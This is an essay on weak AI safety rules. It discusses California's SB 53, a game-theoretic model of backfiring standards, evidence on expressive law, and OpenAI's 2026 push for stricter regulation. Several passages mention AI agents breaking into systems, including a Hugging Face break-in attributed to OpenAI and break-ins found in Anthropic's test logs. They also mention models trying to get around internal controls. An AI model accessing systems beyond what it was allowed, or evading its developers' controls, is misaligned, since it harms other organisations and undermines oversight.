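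The best objection to the fourth premise is, similarly, that outcomes such as incidents exist regardless of the standard and people can count them. Viswanathan and colleagues could judge OHSAS 18001 because a government agency collected injury data using definitions that didn't come from the standard. Potoski and Prakash likewise used regulators' records rather than the auditors' opinions.

Counting bad outcomes works less well for AI, partly because the worst ones are rare. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a standard halves that chance for the five that adopt it. The standard would be very valuable, but the chance of having no catastrophes to compare after ten years would be 0.99^50 × 0.995^50, or about 47 per cent. If the standard had no effect, that chance would still be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

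Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but companies that look carefully may find more of them. Anthropic found its break-ins by reviewing its test logs, and a simple comparison of counts would make a developer that never looked seem safer. Injured workers can report their own injuries, but an organisation may not know that an AI agent has entered its systems.

The fourth premise is therefore roughly true of AI today, but not because of anything essential to standards. A legal duty to report all unauthorised access, which would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, would also produce figures that don't depend on any standard. Researchers could then compare companies that use a standard with those that don't, provided they allowed for how hard each company had looked for unauthorised access.

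### Judging a clause by how people use it

A statute normally names its enforcer and its penalties, so one can assess it largely from its text. A technical standard has neither until buyers, regulators or courts supply them, and the same standard can have very different effects depending on who uses it. For example, Colorado's legislature and the European Commission took opposite views of ISO/IEC 42001, and neither decision is a good reason to call the whole standard symbolic or instrumental.

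The distinction still applies to a particular use of a particular clause. The two invented clauses would have different effects depending on who relied on them.

| | Nobody relies on the standard | Buyers require a certificate | A regulator checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process clause on misuse** | A company has little reason to do more than write the document | Companies hold meetings and keep records, but the quality matters only if buyers read them | The regulator can compare the assessment with what the company released, and penalise a company that skipped it |
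| **Outcome clause with Test T** | Companies publish their scores when they are flattering | Models that fail lose sales, and companies train for the test | The regulator can test with new requests and keep a model that fails off the market |

We can ask the same questions about each cell as about a law. A buyer's contract may provide a penalty if it lets the buyer cancel, and a means of detection if it lets the buyer repeat the test. The presumption of conformity and safe harbours are also uses of this kind, and they help only if the clause addresses the danger and somebody checks that the company follows it.

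The same certificate can therefore be symbolic for one bank and instrumental for another. If the first bank files it without reading further, the supplier has no reason to do more than pass the audit. The second bank might ask for the misuse assessment, test the model on requests the supplier has never seen, and refuse to buy if the results are poor.

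## What weak rules do to safety and to later rules

A rule that requires little of companies can still affect safety indirectly. One company may leave safety work to another, voters may stop worrying, or officials may gain experience that helps them write a stricter law later. So it isn't obvious whether a weak rule is better than none.

### How a low standard can reduce safety

Many AI products pass through two companies. One creates a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, treat the development of such a product as a game with four steps:

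1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the creator, the adapter or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The creator chooses how much performance and safety to build into its model.
4. The adapter chooses how much of each to add.

Each company pays for its own improvements, and each improvement costs more than the last. Revenue rises with the performance and safety of the finished product. Either company can withdraw, and then neither earns anything.

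The simplest version leaves out performance. Let *b* be the safety of the creator's model and *s* the safety of the finished product. In Laufer and colleagues' example, revenue equals *s*, the creator's cost is *b*² and the adapter's cost is (*s* − *b*)². Suppose the companies split the revenue equally.

Without regulation, each company adds safety until any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

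If the regulator requires the adapter to bring the product up to 0.49, slightly below what the companies already achieve, the product becomes less safe. The creator can now invest nothing, because the law obliges the adapter to supply all 0.49 itself. That costs the adapter 0.2401, just under its revenue of 0.245, so it stays in business, and the creator earns 0.245 without spending anything. Without the rule, a creator that invested nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the adapter would have added only 0.25.

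| Rule | Safety of the creator's model | Safety of the product | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate the revenue split once they know the rule. With the minimum safety level at 0.49, the creator then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and does half of the safety work, while the adapter makes no profit. The product's safety level is still 0.49.

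A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but losses can be larger. If the companies split revenue equally, the formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Below 0.375, the creator earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety as long as the companies stay in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with cost curves of this shape, there is always a weak standard that lowers safety when both companies receive part of the revenue.

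Both companies can gain if the regulator also sets a minimum for the creator. Under the last rule in the table, each adds 0.5 of safety at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. They earn more than they did without regulation, and the product is twice as safe.

They couldn't have achieved this through an informal agreement. Once the creator had invested its 0.5, the adapter would have earned 0.25 by keeping the agreement and 0.3125 by breaking it and adding only 0.25. Breaking it would have left the creator with 0.125, so the creator would not have invested. The rule removes the adapter's opportunity to cheat. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest that it may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

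### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that penalties are strict enough for every company to obey the rule or leave the market. If adapters could ignore the minimum without being penalized, the creator couldn't rely on them to make up for its neglect, and would probably keep investing as before. The model therefore covers standards that are low but well enforced, and gives no reason to think that an unenforced law reduces safety.

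The result also depends on customers paying more for safer products. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety voluntarily, so a weak rule would have no voluntary investment to displace.

A less realistic assumption is that safety is a single quantity that everyone can measure and that the adapter can add to whatever it receives. A hospital software company, for example, may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from an AI model it didn't train. The basic model also assumes a single creator with no competitors.

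Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games that included performance as well as safety. Standards again backfired when they were slightly below the level the companies would have reached anyway and applied mainly to the adapter. But nobody has yet shown this effect in real AI companies.

SB 53 doesn't fit the pattern, because its duties fall on the companies that create AI models. The warning applies better to a legislature that regulates only the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. The EU's AI Act covers both developers and users, which is closer to the policy the theoretical model supports, although the two sets of duties take effect at different times.

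### Whether a weak law calms the public

Murray Edelman's theory suggests that a weak law can also do harm by relieving the public pressure that might have produced a strong one. The evidence for this is thin. German newspapers wrote much less about smog after the 1995 Act, but American concern about AI did not disappear after SB 53. Mission Local reported that by September 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. But the letter doesn't refute Edelman, because the summer's break-ins may have revived worries that the law had calmed.

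A weak law can give officials an answer to their critics. When Mission Local asked about the vetoed SB 1047 after the Hugging Face break-in, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom replied that the question "ignores that the Governor signed subsequent legislation in 2025", a reference to SB 53.

A former OpenAI employee told the same outlet that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. If so, California lost time by choosing the milder SB 53 instead. But the delay doesn't make SB 53 worse than no law, which is the relevant comparison when the stricter bill has no chance of passing.

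### Floridi's crying wolf effect

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that urgent international declarations on AI lose their force when nobody acts on them, much as money loses value when a central bank prints too much of it. Governments issued non-binding statements after summits at Bletchley in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Floridi thinks that governments, unlike the boy who cried wolf, are warning of real dangers, but that they fail to follow up their own warnings.

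He expects companies and specialists to notice that nothing happens after a declaration and to discount the next one. Most of the public will see only the summits and reasonably assume that somebody is dealing with the problem. Campaigners may know better, but they will spend time on advisory panels and drafting committees that they could have spent pressing for binding law.

Floridi relies mostly on analogies. Psychologists have found that people respond less to warnings after a series of false alarms, but those people had learned that the danger didn't arrive, which is different from learning that governments do nothing about a danger that exists. Floridi also cites a 2002 study by Oona Hathaway, which found that countries' human rights records were sometimes worse after they ratified human rights treaties, though he acknowledges that other scholars dispute it.

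Floridi's other example is the technology industry's long series of ethical codes between 2004 and 2019, which he says changed little. He served on several of the bodies involved. But the EU later passed binding laws on data, online platforms and AI, so years of ineffective promises did not end the demand for regulation in Europe. Floridi replies that Europe had a powerful regulator and that no international body has comparable authority.

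Floridi doesn't measure public attention or political pressure, but he does state what would prove him wrong, which is evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. He also accepts that some non-binding texts prepare the way for law. He suggests looking for four features:

- a review mechanism or an expiry date
- a timetable for a binding successor
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors
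- some duty to monitor or report

He thinks a text with none of the four is almost certainly a substitute for regulation, but even a text with all four may not lead to regulation if political support collapses.

SB 53 is a statute, so Floridi's argument doesn't apply to it directly, but his list is still useful. The law requires a yearly review of which developers it covers, gives duties to identifiable companies and requires incident reports. By this test it looks more like preparation for stricter rules than a substitute for them, though it lacks one feature on the list, a timetable that would commit legislators to the next step.

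### Obeying a rule that nobody enforces

Some people obey a law simply because it is the law. The best-known evidence for this comes from Swiss elections. If companies behave the same way, a weak rule could change their conduct without much enforcement.

In 1951 five Swiss cantons (similar to states) fined people who did not vote, usually one Swiss franc, which was worth less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished the duty to vote and the fine, at different times. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across the cantons from 1951 to 1999, allowing for lasting differences between cantons and for changes that affected the whole country. She estimated that abolishing the duty lowered turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on whether she gave larger cantons more weight.

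Funk tested whether people had voted to avoid the one-franc fine by looking at the introduction of postal voting, which saved voters far more trouble than the fine had caused them. Postal voting had no significant effect on turnout. She concluded that the law had mattered mainly because it declared voting to be a duty.

The effect varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell by about 16 to 18 points in Aargau, where roughly 80 per cent of people had been voting, but did not change significantly in Zurich, where far fewer had voted. When Funk allowed each canton to follow its own long-term trend, only Aargau still showed a clear fall. She had only four legal changes to study. In some cantons turnout was already falling before the change, so politicians may have abolished the duty to vote because people had stopped observing it.

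Zurich also differed from the other cantons in that it had raised its fine from one franc to ten. Funk suggests that people there may have come to see the fine as the price of staying at home and stopped feeling guilty about it. She treats this as speculation because nearly all the evidence on higher fines comes from one canton. If companies respond the same way, the $1 million maximum fine in a law like SB 53 may be too small to deter a large developer but large enough to budget as the cost of releasing early.

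Later research partly supports Funk. In 2015 the Indian state of Karnataka made voting in village elections compulsory without any penalty. Turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to a study by Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan described in the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. The study is useful because it covers a legislature introducing a duty, whereas Funk studied cantons that removed one.

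Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid were less hopeful about compulsory voting in Switzerland. They question whether it creates a lasting habit, and their results fit a theory in which people adapt quickly when the cost of not voting changes.

A laboratory experiment by Tyran and Feld may help to explain when weak penalties work. Participants could contribute to a common good or leave that to others. Severe penalties stopped almost all free-riding. Mild penalties also worked if participants had approved them in a vote, because they then expected others to contribute and were more willing to do so themselves.

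All of this research is about individuals, and companies may respond differently. Employees might still take a legal duty more seriously than a company policy, and public frameworks let each developer see what its competitors have promised. Zhu's small sample of framework revisions shows little sign of a large effect so far.

Funk's results may be more relevant to repeal. Aargau's small fine for not voting seems to have helped maintain a norm that most people already followed, and turnout fell sharply when the duty to vote ended. SB 53 similarly made safety frameworks mandatory when several developers already published them. Even if California never collects a fine under the law, those developers could take its repeal as a sign that frameworks are now optional.

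### Offices, staff and data

A weak reporting law can also give a government the means to run a stronger one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's Office of Emergency Services had to set up a system for receiving incident reports, including reports from the public. A later legislature could change what developers must report without creating an office to receive the reports.

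The office also seems to be hiring specialists. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, lists co-author Michael Chen, who worked on it at the University of Oxford, as now employed by the Office of Emergency Services. One appointment is weak evidence, and companies are recruiting from the same small group of specialists. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind SB 53, has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to *Trust but Verify* has moved to OpenAI.

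The law has been less successful at producing data, since most of what the state knew about the summer's break-ins came from voluntary disclosures and the press. An office that receives no reports may gain experience running a reporting portal, but it may not learn much about AI.

### Whether SB 53 led to stronger laws

Supporters of SB 53 hope it will make stricter legislation easier to pass. Ziosi and her Carnegie colleagues write that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The order of events only partly supports this claim.

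| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act after agreeing changes that bring it close to SB 53 |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts a frontier AI law with yearly outside audits |
| 16–21 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in and OpenAI accepts responsibility |
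| 22 August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national rules |

New York's legislators passed their act three months before SB 53, so SB 53 can't be the reason they passed it, but it did make the final text milder. A weak law in one state can therefore limit how strict another state's law is, especially when a governor wants to reassure companies that they won't face stricter rules than they do elsewhere.

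Illinois is better evidence for the foothold theory. Its legislature borrowed much of California's approach, including the disputed definition of a critical safety incident, and added an audit requirement. It acted before the break-ins became public, so they can't explain its decision.

Even in Illinois, nobody can be sure what would have happened without SB 53. Legislators could have started from SB 1047 or New York's original bill, both of which were stricter, and rapid progress in AI might have persuaded them to act anyway. Having SB 53's tested text probably made their work easier. It also let them answer companies that objected to unfamiliar duties, because those companies already complied with most of them in California.

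*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists further state bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. This consensus would support the foothold theory if several states follow Illinois and add audits, because SB 53 would then have made stronger rules easier to pass. It would count against the theory if SB 53 spreads a weak rule, with every state adopting frameworks and then stopping there.

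### Why OpenAI asked for stricter rules

On 22 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The change would require developers to monitor their models during training and testing for behaviour that could defeat other organisations' security and expose confidential information, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging Face*. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, including protection against models that try to get around internal controls.

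In September OpenAI urged Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the proposal also included evaluation before release. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, which contained versions of most of these duties.

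The break-ins are the most obvious explanation for the change. OpenAI made its first request a month after it accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, and the monitoring duty it proposed closely matches what had gone wrong. OpenAI gave a slightly different reason, writing in September that it had reconsidered some California bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. Neither explanation depends on anything the company or the state learned from SB 53.

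The change may also be smaller than it looks. Diario TI points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, which reporters often cite as opposition to SB 53, never mentioned the bill by name. In the letter, OpenAI asked for state rules to fit with federal and international ones. In 2026 the company began describing compatible state laws as a foundation for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". If it adopted that position before July, the incidents strengthened support it had already given.

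OpenAI may have commercial motives too. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may prefer one predictable national law to a growing number of state ones. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior executive endorsed outside reviews like those proposed in the federal FRONTIER Act. As introduced, that bill would also have prevented states from adding their own duties on the same subjects, though OpenAI promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted.

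Laufer and colleagues' idea of a commitment device offers another possible motive. A developer that wants to spend more on safety may welcome a law that forces others to do the same. But their model concerns a creator and an adapter, while OpenAI's main worry is presumably other creators. The largest gains in the model come from setting standards for both the creator and the adapter, whereas OpenAI wanted to limit the duties to a few large laboratories and spare start-ups, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada*.

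SB 53 seems to have influenced the form of OpenAI's request more than its timing. Because the law already existed, the company could propose additions to it, and legislators could ask at a public hearing why nobody had filed a report. They learned from the answer which definition needed changing. Without SB 53, legislators would first have had to decide which companies to cover and which office should receive the reports. The incidents probably created the pressure for stricter rules, and SB 53 made it easier to turn that pressure into a specific proposal.

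A company risks very little by asking for stricter rules until legislators write them. California's legislative session ended nine days after OpenAI's August statement, so there was hardly time to amend SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI's September post also didn't name a federal bill. In 2027 California's legislators can draft the monitoring duty, and OpenAI will have to decide whether to support their text, including any penalty they attach.
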